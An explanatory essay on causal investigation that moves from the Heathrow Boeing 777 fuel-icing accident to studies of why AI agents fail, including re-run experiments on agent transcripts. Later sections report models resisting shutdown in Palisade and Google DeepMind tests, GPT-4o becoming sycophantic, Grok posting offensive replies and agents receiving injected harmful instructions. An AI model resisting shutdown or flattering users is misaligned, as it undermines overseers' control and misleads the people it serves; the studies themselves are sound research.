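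Two years later, Sleight and Carter (2010), in *Report on the accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport*, concluded for the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) that ice had probably come loose in the fuel system and blocked the flow to both engines. Nobody had seen any ice, and when investigators pushed a camera probe through the fuel pipes nine days after the crash, they found no blockage. Any ice would have melted by then, so clear pipes were equally likely whether or not ice had blocked them (a likelihood ratio of 1). Investigators could not settle the question by looking for leftover water either, because all jet fuel contains some water and the fire crews had pumped foam into the ruptured centre tank.

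### Why the engines lost thrust

The engines kept running, but on too little fuel. According to the AAIB's *Interim Report* (2008), data from the aircraft's flight data recorder and a second recorder used for maintenance show that as the thrust fell, the engines' control computers opened the fuel valves fully. Each engine should then have received more than 38,000 pounds of fuel an hour, but the left one got about 5,000 and the right one about 6,000. The computers had responded correctly, so something must have been restricting the fuel before it reached the valves.

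The wreck contained one physical trace of this shortage. Both high-pressure fuel pumps had fresh marks on their outlet side from cavitation, the formation and collapse of bubbles in a liquid. The pump's manufacturer ran a new pump for 60 seconds with abnormally low inlet pressure and a flow of 5,000 pounds an hour, which left identical marks. The manufacturer had seen such marks on only one other pump in service, after a different part had failed. The marks were nearly conclusive evidence of a fuel shortage, but they did not show what had caused it.

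Investigators then eliminated other causes. Cold fuel can form wax, but samples from this aircraft formed none above −57°C, and the lowest fuel temperature on the flight was −34°C. Recordings show that the shut-off valves stayed open, and engineers could not make one close by exposing its controls to strong radio signals. The low-pressure warnings for the pumps in the fuel tanks never came on, so the blockage was probably between those pumps and the high-pressure pumps.

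Investigators also found several things that looked suspicious: a plastic scraper of the kind Boeing's workers use when closing the tanks, a piece of black tape, a scrap of fabric or paper, an unscrewed pipe joint and a valve that stuck. Anyone who takes a whole aircraft apart is likely to find something out of order, just as anyone who checks 20 candidate causes is likely to find a false match.

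But the explanation had to account for both engines, which were drawing fuel from separate tanks. A scraper in the right tank could not have starved the left engine. Even if unrelated blockages occurred in an engine once every thousand hours, the chance of one starting in any particular seven seconds would be about 1 in 500,000. The two engines probably lost thrust for the same reason, and both had been running on very cold fuel for hours.

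### How ice became the main suspect

The recordings, the pump marks and the fuel samples existed whether or not anyone suspected ice. The AAIB had reported the pump marks by May 2008, and in September it announced that the restriction was "most probably due to ice". Boeing's engineers had already been trying to grow ice in a test rig, so the suspicion of ice came before the announcement.

At that point the case for ice rested largely on the failure of other explanations, and the investigators might have overlooked one. They also had to work out how ice could have caused this particular loss of thrust. They considered whether ice had grown in one place until it blocked about 95% of the passage, or had lined the fuel pipes, broken loose and jammed further along.

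Each engine has a heat exchanger, where the fuel flows through 1,180 narrow tubes surrounded by hot oil. The oil warms the fuel to protect the parts beyond the exchanger from ice. The tubes were an obvious place for loose ice to get stuck. But the autothrottle, which controls thrust automatically, had commanded more thrust four times during the approach, and the engines had responded normally to the first three commands. Tests by Rolls-Royce, which made the engines, indicated that ice already blocking the heat exchanger would have reduced thrust at the first command. The investigators therefore ruled out a gradual build-up of ice there, but not ice arriving suddenly.

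### Comparing the flight with 13,000 others

Statisticians from QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, helped the investigators compare Flight 38 with other Boeing 777 flights. They obtained minimum fuel temperatures for about 141,000 flights, and fewer than 0.2% had been as cold as Flight 38. They then examined about 13,000 flights with Rolls-Royce engines in more detail:

- On 70 of these flights, the fuel was at −22°C or colder during the approach, as it was on Flight 38.
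- On about 10%, fuel flow stayed below 10,000 pounds an hour when the aircraft climbed from one cruising height to another. On Flight 38 it stayed below 9,000.
- On about 10%, fuel flow rose above 10,000 pounds an hour during the approach. On Flight 38 it exceeded 12,000.

None of these features was unique, but the AAIB considered the combination unusual.

But if the statisticians had compared 20 unrelated features, about a third of ordinary flights would have fallen in the most extreme tenth on at least three of them. The combination on Flight 38 is stronger evidence than a chance combination like that because each feature has a role in the ice hypothesis. Ice can build up when cold fuel flows slowly for a long time, and a sudden increase in flow can shake it loose.

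The comparison was also limited as a test of whether the three features were dangerous in combination. None of the other flights had lost thrust in this way, but if the features were independent, fewer than one flight in 13,000 would have all three. The comparison does show that very cold fuel alone was not enough to cause the accident, since some flights had colder fuel than Flight 38 and landed normally.

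### Making ice on the ground

The investigators considered flying a Boeing 777 in similar conditions, or putting one in a refrigerated test chamber in Florida. They could not control the weather on a test flight, and ice might never have formed. They would also have had trouble detecting any ice, because cold fuel containing ice is too cloudy for cameras and the fuel pressure would barely change until ice had blocked most of a pipe.

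Boeing instead tested parts of the fuel system on a rig. In the early tests, engineers injected water into cold fuel, and the ice that formed partly blocked the heat exchanger. But they had used far more water than fuel normally contains, and did not know whether that much ice could form on a real flight.

Once ice had become the main suspected cause, the investigators tested whether it could build up in the aircraft's fuel pipes. The AAIB's *Interim Report 2* (2009) describes how they rebuilt their test rig with most of the right-hand fuel pipes from the crashed aircraft, then ran fuel through them for hours at about Flight 38's cruise flow rate. At −12°C and −20°C, ice one or two millimetres thick coated the inside of the pipes. At −34°C very little formed, but ice that had formed in warmer fuel stayed in place as the fuel cooled. Twice, the ice in the pipes near the engine melted into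 about 90 millilitres of water. In other tests, 25 millilitres had been enough to restrict flow through the heat exchanger.

The engineers also increased the flow to see whether the ice would come loose. It stayed in place after three hours of build-up but came loose after six. In one run, the loosened ice cut the flow through an unheated exchanger to 6,000 pounds an hour, close to the figures from the accident. However, ice had also collected on a pump's inlet screen in that run. This probably did not happen on Flight 38, because it would have set off a low-pressure warning.

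In a later run with hot oil in the exchanger and no sign of ice on the screen, the flow peaked at 19,000 pounds an hour and fell to 17,000. Ice had therefore come off the pipes and restricted a working heat exchanger, though much less than on the accident flight. The engineers aimed for 90 parts of water per million in the fuel, but the fuel loaded in Beijing probably contained no more than 70, so ice may have formed somewhat more easily in the tests than on the flight. Results also varied widely between runs under the same conditions.

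These experiments support the general causal claim that ice can build up in this fuel system, come loose and restrict the flow to an engine. They could have counted against the ice hypothesis if no ice had stuck to the pipes, or if it had never come loose. But ice could behave this way on a rig even if something else caused the accident.

Some of the engine tests did not fit a blockage at the heat exchanger very well. Rolls-Royce engineers restricted the fuel supply to a real engine using a metal plate with a hole in it. The fluctuations in pressure and fuel flow matched the accident best when the plate was at least 25 feet upstream of the point where the fuel line enters the pylon that holds the engine. With the plate there, the engine could use the fuel left in the pipe to speed up three times before losing thrust on the fourth attempt. But nobody had got ice to block the pipes in that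 location.

The investigators pointed out that a fixed plate does not move or pack together as ice does, and that the engine tests used warm fuel. This is a reasonable explanation for the mismatch, but they thought of it after seeing the result. They still allowed that ice elsewhere in the system might have contributed.

### A second aircraft and another look at the recordings

In late November 2008, less than three months after the AAIB had named ice as the probable cause, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 777 with the same type of engine was flying from Shanghai to Atlanta when its right engine lost thrust at 39,000 feet over Montana. The crew followed a procedure introduced after the Heathrow accident, and the engine recovered.

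The Delta incident happened during cruise and affected only one engine, but the fuel was at about the same temperature as on Flight 38 when the thrust fell. The engine's recovery also fits ice better than debris or a broken part, because in the rig tests hot oil always melted the ice at the heat exchanger once engineers reduced the fuel flow to idle. The incident was use-novel, but it mainly supports the general claim that these aircraft could lose thrust through icing, just as further accidents with the same make of tyre would mainly support a general claim about that tyre.

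It also drew attention to a sign that could show where the ice had lodged. If ice blocks the heat exchanger, the fuel cools the oil less effectively and the oil should get hotter, as it did on the Delta aircraft. The investigators had already looked for this sign on Flight 38, but the temperature sensors react slowly, and the investigators could not find a meaningful trend.

They then re-examined the oil pressure, which responds more quickly because oil gets thinner as it warms. When the engines sped up for the last time, oil pressure rose in the left engine, as it should, but began to fall in the right engine before that engine lost thrust. This suggests that the right engine's oil was getting hotter because ice had reached the heat exchanger.

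The falling pressure confirmed a prediction about the past, but the test was imperfect. The investigators turned to pressure only after finding nothing useful in the temperature data, and trying two measurements roughly doubles the chance of a false match. They also had only a few readings. But they had a physical reason to choose pressure, and the drop is hard to explain if the blockage was far from the heat exchanger.

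The investigators could not check the left engine in the same way because the maintenance recorder's data ends just after that engine lost thrust. The recorder held about 45 seconds of data in temporary memory before saving it, so it lost the last part of the flight.

The wording of the final report reflects this difference. Sleight and Carter write that the investigation "determined" that the restriction in the right engine was at the heat exchanger, and that this was "most likely" the case for the left engine. They list the release of ice among the "probable causal factors" for both engines. "Determined" seems strong for a conclusion based on a few oil-pressure readings, even with the rig tests, but they are right to be less certain about the left engine, for which data were missing.

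### How an investigation differs from a controlled test

The Flight 38 investigation included many controlled tests, such as running a pump with and without enough fuel, but the investigation as a whole was not itself a controlled test.

| | Incident investigation | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | What caused this event? | Does changing one thing change the outcome? |
| **What people can vary** | Nothing in the event itself, only later reconstructions of parts of it | The suspected cause, while they hold other conditions steady or randomise them |
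| **Comparison available** | Similar events, and ordinary cases in which nothing went wrong | Runs or groups without the suspected cause |
| **Purpose** | To prevent another event, not to assign blame | To measure an effect or try to refute a hypothesis |
| **When to stop** | No fixed point; usually when the explanation seems good enough to act on | After the number of runs or participants in the plan |
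| **Form of the conclusion** | A singular causal claim, often with a word such as "probably", plus recommendations | A general causal claim, usually with an estimate and a margin of error |

The purpose in the table comes from Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets the international rules for accident investigations. The AAIB's reports on Flight 38 likewise state that their sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

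This purpose affects how much evidence investigators need before they act. In September 2008, the AAIB asked regulators to introduce temporary measures against ice while admitting that it did not yet know exactly how ice had restricted the fuel flow. That was sensible, because another accident might have killed hundreds of people. But such a recommendation shows only that a cause was likely enough to justify a precaution, so it is not proof of the cause.

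### Where the search for a root cause stops

Investigators can always ask what caused a cause. *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program* describes a popular method called the "five whys", in which a team keeps asking why a problem happened until it finds one or more root causes. In the accident at the bend in the road, an investigator might trace the burst tyre to its age, then to a missed inspection, then to the owner's lack of money. The facts of the accident don't determine where she should stop.

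In 1990 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that people tend to stop looking for a cause when they reach something familiar that seems a reasonable explanation, or something they know how to fix. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, makes a similar point in *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, quoting Nietzsche's remark that people find it comforting to trace the unknown back to something familiar.

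Stopping at a familiar cause is a more serious problem than stopping at a fixable one, because the familiar cause may be wrong. If the Flight 38 investigators had settled for the plastic scraper, they would have been wrong. An explanation that stops at a fixable cause may be incomplete but still true. Ice blocking a heat exchanger was not a familiar explanation, since the AAIB knew of nobody who had tested for it before. It was fixable, though, and Rolls-Royce soon developed a modified heat exchanger.

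Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, objects to explaining accidents as chains of events. In *Engineering a Safer World* she argues that investigators choose subjectively which events to include and tend to discount factors that belong to the system as a whole. She treats safety as a matter of control, so she would ask why designers, managers and regulators had failed to keep the system within safe limits.

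The AAIB went some way in this direction. The heat exchanger had met every certification requirement, but those requirements did not cover a sudden release of ice. Much of the industry's guidance on icing came from research in the 1950s, and aircraft had since become larger and made longer flights. The investigators recommended new research and a review of the requirements, as well as a change to the heat exchanger. They could use Leveson's questions to go further and ask, for example, why the industry had relied on such old research, but a fuel rig would not help answer those questions.

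Critics have been especially harsh about hospitals' use of root-cause analysis to investigate serious incidents. In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Mohammad Farhad Peerally and colleagues argued that the method's name encourages people to look for a single cause, and that hospitals miss patterns across incidents by investigating them one at a time. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a 2025 review of work on mental health services, cites research suggesting that investigators there rarely find root causes. It also cites the view that the method is badly suited to rare and complex events such as suicide.

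A suicide is much harder to investigate than a loss of thrust. The AAIB had recordings of the event, data from 13,000 comparable flights and engineers who could test how ice behaves in fuel. Someone investigating a suicide usually has records and interviews, but much weaker general knowledge of what would have changed the outcome. They can list plausible contributing factors but may be unable to tell which ones mattered.

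The remedies hospitals choose also give Rasmussen some support. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* reports a study by Kellogg and colleagues, who found that root-cause analyses most often led to more training or a reminder of existing policy. Both are easy to recommend after almost any incident, whatever caused it.

### Choosing one cause among several

Defenders of root-cause analysis can reply that it need not assume a single cause. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study of care-home residents, describes the method as assuming that several causes together produce an event. Mira Solves, Carrillo and colleagues (2019), in *Root Cause?*, say that many health care incidents have more than one cause, and that remote causes matter as much as immediate ones.

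On Flight 38, the engines probably lost thrust only because three things were present together: water in the fuel, a long period of slow fuel flow, and the design of the heat exchanger. If so, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident, and each counts as a root cause. The investigators could reasonably concentrate on the heat exchanger because it was the easiest to change. An anti-icing additive, which air forces had used for decades, might also have worked, but airports all over the world would have had to change how they handle fuel. The heat exchanger was chosen for reasons of cost and practicality, which does not imply that the water mattered less.

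This defence works only if the chosen factor was a cause of the accident. Even then, removing the factor might not prevent similar accidents, because ice could block a different part or the fuel system of a different kind of aircraft. The AAIB therefore asked regulators to consider whether other combinations of aircraft and engine had the same weakness.

### What a successful fix shows

If airlines fit the modified heat exchanger and no Boeing 777 loses thrust in this way again, that would be weak evidence that the investigators found the right cause, as with the safe shuttle flight after *Challenger*. We can work out how weak from how rare the accident was.

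According to the AAIB, Boeing 777s with this type of engine had flown 6.5 million hours by July 2008, with one such event. If the underlying rate is one in 6.5 million hours and the fix does nothing, the chance of no further event in the next million hours is e^(−1/6.5), or about 86%, compared with 100% if the fix works perfectly. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.86, or about 1.2, so a million hours without another event would be only very weak evidence that the fix works.

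After another 6.5 million hours without an event, the ratio would be only about 2.7. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 19 million hours. Counting the Delta incident roughly doubles the estimated rate and halves the hours needed, to about 10 million. Even 10 million may be too few, because people usually estimate an accident's rate only after one has happened, which is likely to make the estimate too high.

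A long safe period also doesn't show which change was responsible. Crews had new procedures, the engines had a new heat exchanger, and an airline might have changed its routes or its fuel. A heat exchanger that tolerates ice better could also prevent future accidents even if ice had not caused this one.

Investigators would learn much more if the fix failed. A single loss of thrust with the new heat exchanger, in similar conditions and with the same rise in oil temperature, would be strong evidence that the modification had not worked as expected. They would then have to ask whether ice had blocked the fuel in some other way or whether they had been wrong about the ice.

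Engineers can test a fix without waiting millions of flight hours, however, by sending the same amount of ice into the old and new heat exchangers on a rig and comparing the flow. The rig lets them repeat a very rare event often enough to study it. The test can show whether ice restricts the flow less in the new design, but the evidence that ice caused the accident still has to come from the flight itself.

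## Re-running an AI failure with one thing changed

The Flight 38 investigators had to rebuild part of an aircraft to learn how ice behaves in a fuel system. When an AI system fails, its developers can often run the same system again. They restore the system to the point just before a suspected mistake, change one thing, and see whether it still fails. They might change a step of the run, an instruction, or part of the system's training.

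Investigators cannot always re-run an AI failure. They could not re-run the model after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. When they can, they are able to repeat nearly the same event without the supposed cause and see what happens, which nobody could do for the extinction of the dinosaurs or for Ann's headache.

### Finding the mistake by reading the transcript

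An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. Its transcript is the stored record of what it read, wrote and did. Suppose several agents work together on a question, exchange 50 messages, and give a wrong answer. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the decisive error in a failed run as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Someone who calls a step the decisive error is making a singular causal claim, meaning a claim about what caused one particular event, as an accident investigator does when she names a root cause.

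Zhang and colleagues collected failed runs from 127 groups of agents in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the transcripts and naming the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. But they did not rerun the agents with the decisive steps corrected, so the labels record what the experts thought would have happened.

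Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole transcript at once, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was best at naming the right step when it read one step at a time, but its 14.2% success rate was hardly better than the 12% or so expected from random guessing.

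Some of the labels may be wrong. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 labels and considered 14 uncertain. In seven of the 14, they found no clear error at the step the experts had named. In nine, the agents had given up on one plan and tried another, so the run contained several attempts, each with its own mistakes. GPT-5, a newer model, agreed with the experts' choice of step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

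Information from inside a model has not made the task easy either. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads each step. These numbers did little to separate root-cause steps from the others, so the team had to train a second system to transform them into something more useful.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models did better on a general question. Every method correctly identified which agent in one group had made the most decisive errors across all the group's failures. But such totals can mislead. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examines how harmful instructions reached agents in a collection of attacks. Responses from online services carried the instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of all the tasks that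 Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. The total therefore reflects how the tasks were built and is not evidence that agents are more vulnerable to attacks of this kind.

### Editing the suspected step

Ma and colleagues built DoVer, a system that tests a suspected mistake by changing it. A language model reads the transcript of a failed run, divides it into attempts, and proposes what went wrong in each. It then rewrites the plan or instruction at that point, and the agents continue from there. The published Who&When transcripts did not contain enough information to restart the original runs, so Ma and colleagues gave agents the same tasks again and worked with the new failures.

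They ran each edited version three times. They counted the hypothesis as validated if at least two runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit but still failed and made little progress. Many cases were undecided, often because the agents did not follow the edited instruction. The tasks came from AssistantBench and GAIA, two sets of questions that mostly require searching the web.

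| Tasks | Hypotheses tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, as in Who&When | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

Altogether, Ma and colleagues validated 49 of the 234 hypotheses, refuted 46, and could not settle the other 139. Explanations a language model gives after reading a transcript are therefore often refuted when someone tests them.

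One of the model's refuted hypotheses was that the agents had answered a question about a train timetable incorrectly because one of them could not find a data file. DoVer instructed that agent to open the file. The agent did so, but the group still gave a wrong answer. The agent had already opened the file in the original run, so a careful reader could have rejected the hypothesis without a re-run.

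In an undecided case, DoVer told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for doing so. Ma and colleagues added one and improved how the agent handled PDF files. DoVer could then repair this run and two others. Because both the tools and the instructions had changed, these repairs don't show that the original instruction was the mistake.

The word "refuted" is also too strong in some cases. Suppose an agent misreads a date and later uses the wrong currency, and either mistake alone would make the answer wrong. Correcting only one still leaves the answer wrong, so DoVer would count both hypotheses as refuted, although the agent made both mistakes. The patch of oil beyond the burst tyre creates the same difficulty for someone looking for a root cause.

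A successful edit can mislead in the opposite direction. If DoVer gives an agent clearer instructions, they may make a run succeed even though it first failed for a reason other than the one being tested, just as a better heat exchanger could prevent accidents that ice did not cause.

### Runs that would have recovered anyway

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent that fails once may succeed the next time with nothing changed. If unchanged re-runs of a task succeed 20% of the time, then re-runs with an edit that makes no difference will succeed at least two times out of three about 10% of the time. Ma and colleagues validated 15–16% of their hypotheses on the two harder sets of tasks, so it matters a good deal how often those runs would have succeeded without an edit.

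The DoVer paper's main results don't include unchanged re-runs for comparison. The paper does test two methods in which a model criticises its final answer and tries to improve it, and neither rescued any of 26 failed runs. But these methods start at the end of the run, so their results don't show how often agents would succeed if they resumed from the step that DoVer edited, without the edit.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, added the missing comparison. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Another model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. Canale and Soulis restore the office to its exact state before that step, substitute the proposed action, and let the original agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's original action, which serves as a control, like the placebo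 in a drug trial. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

They kept only the 62 failures that unchanged re-runs rarely repaired. On average, 3.5% of those re-runs succeeded. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models they tested, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but no model was clearly better than any other after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

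The replacement action could not include any message to the agent, so a model could not raise its score by adding helpful advice. However, Canale and Soulis point out that their score rewards an effective intervention, which may come later than the earliest cause of the failure. They also selected stable failures, so their results provide little evidence about runs that fail only occasionally.

Naagarajan and Streif report another reason to distrust untested labels. On existing sets of labelled failures, always naming the last step would match the label 67–96% of the time, but among failures whose decisive step a re-run could confirm, the same guess did little better than chance. Someone reading a transcript can easily see the last mistake before a failure, but correcting it may come too late to prevent the failure.

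Canale and Soulis also compared explaining a failure with preventing it. Five models monitored the same runs live, without being told how they would end, and could replace one action before the agent did something irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing runs after being told that they had failed, but it was the weakest of the five at live monitoring, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. The comparison is not perfectly even, because a live supervisor could act only at certain steps and lost points for each interruption. But it suggests that a model's success at explaining known failures is a poor guide to whether it would have predicted them.

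Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, whose makers took successful runs, replayed each one up to a chosen step, and inserted an error there. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes, although inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports validated repairs for 42.7% of failed runs. Where a system cannot be re-run, CausalFlow predicts the outcome instead, and that prediction is another untested hypothesis. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) adds that the re-run should use the same model that failed, because a repair that works for one model may not work for another.

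### From ten re-runs back to the original run

Suppose an agent books the wrong flight, and its developers suspect that it misread a date. They restore the run to the point where it read the date and continue it ten times with the misreading left in place. Eight runs fail. They then correct the date and continue ten more times, and three fail. What is the probability that the original run would have succeeded if the agent had read the date correctly?

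If we ignore sampling error, the formula used for Ann's aspirin gives a probability of causation between 62.5% and 87.5%. But sampling error is large with so few runs. If the true failure rates were 65% and 45%, neither eight failures out of ten nor three out of ten would be surprising, and the lower bound would be only 31%. DoVer's three runs per edit would give an even rougher estimate.

The developers could run the agent thousands of times to measure the two rates precisely, but they would still have a range, as researchers would after a larger aspirin trial. The original run made its own random choices, and each re-run makes new ones. The re-runs therefore test the general claim that runs starting from this point fail more often with the misreading than without it. The developers have to infer the singular claim, that the misreading caused this failure, from the rates.

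This inference is safer than the one from a drug trial to Ann. Ann may differ from the people in the trial in many ways, but the re-runs share the original run's model, task and history up to the suspected step. They can differ only in their random choices and in anything that has changed in the outside world.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for this randomness by rerunning one step many times and measuring how the outcomes shift, rather than checking whether a single corrected run succeeds. Its tests used artificial examples with known causes, so they show that the calculation works but not how well it would work on real failures.

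If the developers could also repeat the random choices, they could correct the date and see how the original run would have gone. They would then know both outcomes for the same run, which nobody can know for Ann.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how hard such an exact repetition is. They used a fixed program in place of a language model and let its tools fail at random. They saved the state of the system at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The five copies always behaved like one another, but at 9 of the 24 points they differed from the original run. When the tools failed more often, the copies differed from the original at 20 of the 24 points. The saved state left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original.

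The failed copies agreed perfectly with one another, so comparing them only with one another would not have revealed the failure. In this experiment the differences never changed the final result of a run, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure what such differences do when a language model is choosing the actions. They also note that exact repetition may be impossible with models that run on a company's servers. Even where it is possible, a correction changes the text the model reads, so the model may produce different words from the same random numbers. Two wordings of the same correction could therefore give different results.

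### Changing one instruction

Re-runs work best for general claims, such as a claim about why a model tends to behave a certain way. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some models resisted being shut down. In its tests, a model works through a series of maths problems and learns partway through that asking for the next problem will shut it down. Some people took the results as evidence of self-preservation.

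Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda thought the instructions might be the cause. The model had been asked to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they describe running several versions of a similar test on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem.

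| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| In advance, to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| The original instructions, with shutdown only after it finishes the problems | 100% |

The jump from 84% to 100% shows that the wording of the instructions matters, but not why the model resisted under the old wording. Aspirin relieves a headache, but a lack of aspirin didn't cause it. A model with a weak preference for staying on might also allow itself to be shut down when told to.

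The version with the later shutdown is a better test of self-preservation. The model still faces a shutdown and has no new instruction about priorities, but shutting down no longer stops it from finishing its work. A model that wanted to stay on for its own sake should still resist at least sometimes. Gemini never resisted in 1,000 runs, and a resistance rate above about 0.3% would very probably have produced at least one case. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that this test provides little evidence for self-preservation, but they do not claim to have ruled it out.

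They had rewritten the instructions after reading what Gemini wrote in runs where it did not comply, so they had partly fitted the new wording to Gemini. They therefore tried the same wording on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which they had not used when writing it. Both complied in all 500 runs of each version. This tested a prediction that could have failed.

Besides changing the order of priorities, Rajamanoharan and Nanda added an instruction to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes stopped without asking when it thought stopping was how to accept the shutdown. Some of the runs they had counted as non-compliant may therefore have come from a misunderstanding about what to do, not an attempt to avoid shutdown.

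Palisade also made the instructions clearer in later experiments, and resistance fell but did not disappear. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the test, it worked less well than their own wording. Palisade has since said that an instruction giving shutdown priority over everything else did not eliminate resistance in every model it tried. The perfect compliance in the Google DeepMind tests may therefore not hold for other models or settings.

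By then the two groups largely agreed about the cause. Palisade's researchers said they had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and that the resistance came mainly from something like a drive to finish the task. A reader of the Google DeepMind post argued that this drive is itself worrying, because staying on is useful for almost any task. A model that works this out may resist shutdown in many situations without valuing its own survival. On this view, a clear instruction stops one unwanted behaviour without changing the reasoning that produced it.

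In reply, another commenter distinguished resisting shutdown because it would interrupt the current task from a general tendency to stay on, which training might produce. The tests support the first, and the commenter saw no further evidence in them for the second. That seems like a correct reading of the tests, but the first reader's concern does not depend on a general tendency to stay on. To test that concern, researchers would have to see whether models resist shutdown in other settings where it would interrupt a task.

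The artificial setting also limits the conclusions. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply, its written reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share was 89% among non-compliant runs in which it had been told to allow a shutdown. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that if a test contains conflicting instructions or similar flaws, an investigation is likely to uncover those flaws rather than the model's motives.

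### Removing several reasons at once

An ablation removes one component to see whether a behaviour disappears. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson used this method on the model Kimi K2.5. They asked it to improve an email to investors, and it found in the company's files that the main client was using the product to watch ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning to the email.

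When Aditya and Gerson replaced the troubling file with a harmless one, Kimi never added a warning. When they removed only the material about ethics, the warning rate fell to 35%. Other single changes, such as removing legal concerns, lowered it by about 10 points at most. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together.

These are rates, so they give only a range for a single run. If Kimi added a warning, the probability that it would not have done so without the ethical material is between 46% and 100%. Kimi's own explanations do little to narrow this range, because it usually gave many reasons at once, and removing the reason it gave most often did not have the largest effect.

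Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first. After Aditya and Gerson removed several other reasons, the same change lowered the rate from 18% to 13%. They think stronger reasons had masked the effect of a weaker one, much as a backup assassin can mask the effect of a shot. But each version would need at least 400 runs to clearly distinguish a five-point gap from chance.

Aditya and Gerson also ask how an investigator can know exactly what she has changed. If she deletes the paragraphs about ethics, the file also becomes shorter and less alarming. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest replacing the paragraphs with harmless text of the same length. In an unusually clean experiment, Chen and colleagues took a false statement from a model's own reasoning and presented it in the same words as if it came from a user or a tool. The models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely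 to correct the statement. Since the words had not changed, their apparent source must have made the difference.

Investigators have one less check on these interpretations when they cannot read a model's full reasoning. In the comments on *Why did my model do that?*, the investigators discuss a different test, in which changing the prompt had produced evidence against self-preservation as a motive. They got similar results with OpenAI's o3 but were less confident about that model because they could not read its full reasoning.

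Companies also use ablation on real incidents. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting what the company later called "horrific" replies. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update that accidentally brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement that it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. The company named three, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people.

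This was the right kind of test for that claim. Anyone with access to the system can delete a line, show Grok the same posts again, and count the offensive replies. To judge how much each line contributed, outsiders would need the counts from deleting each line alone and from deleting the lines together. The Kimi experiments show why single deletions may not be enough.

### Which change made GPT-4o flatter its users?

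Deleting an instruction takes minutes, but removing a change from a model's training means training the model again. The need to retrain makes it much harder to find the cause of an incident like the one in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and users found it had become sycophantic. It flattered them and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it.

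*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things.

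OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they might have made the model sycophantic. It believed they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal had probably made the problem worse.

In its account, OpenAI reports no ablation, such as retraining the model without the new signal. It gives no figures for how strongly the ratings favoured agreeable answers or how much sycophancy each change produced. It says it had seen some cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect.

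The withdrawal is good evidence for the simpler claim that something in the update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The behaviour appeared with the update, and OpenAI restored the earlier version because it was more balanced. But the withdrawal reversed all the changes at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. OpenAI had also reduced the problem beforehand by changing the model's instructions, but that does not identify the cause in training either, because new instructions can reduce a behaviour without reversing what caused it.

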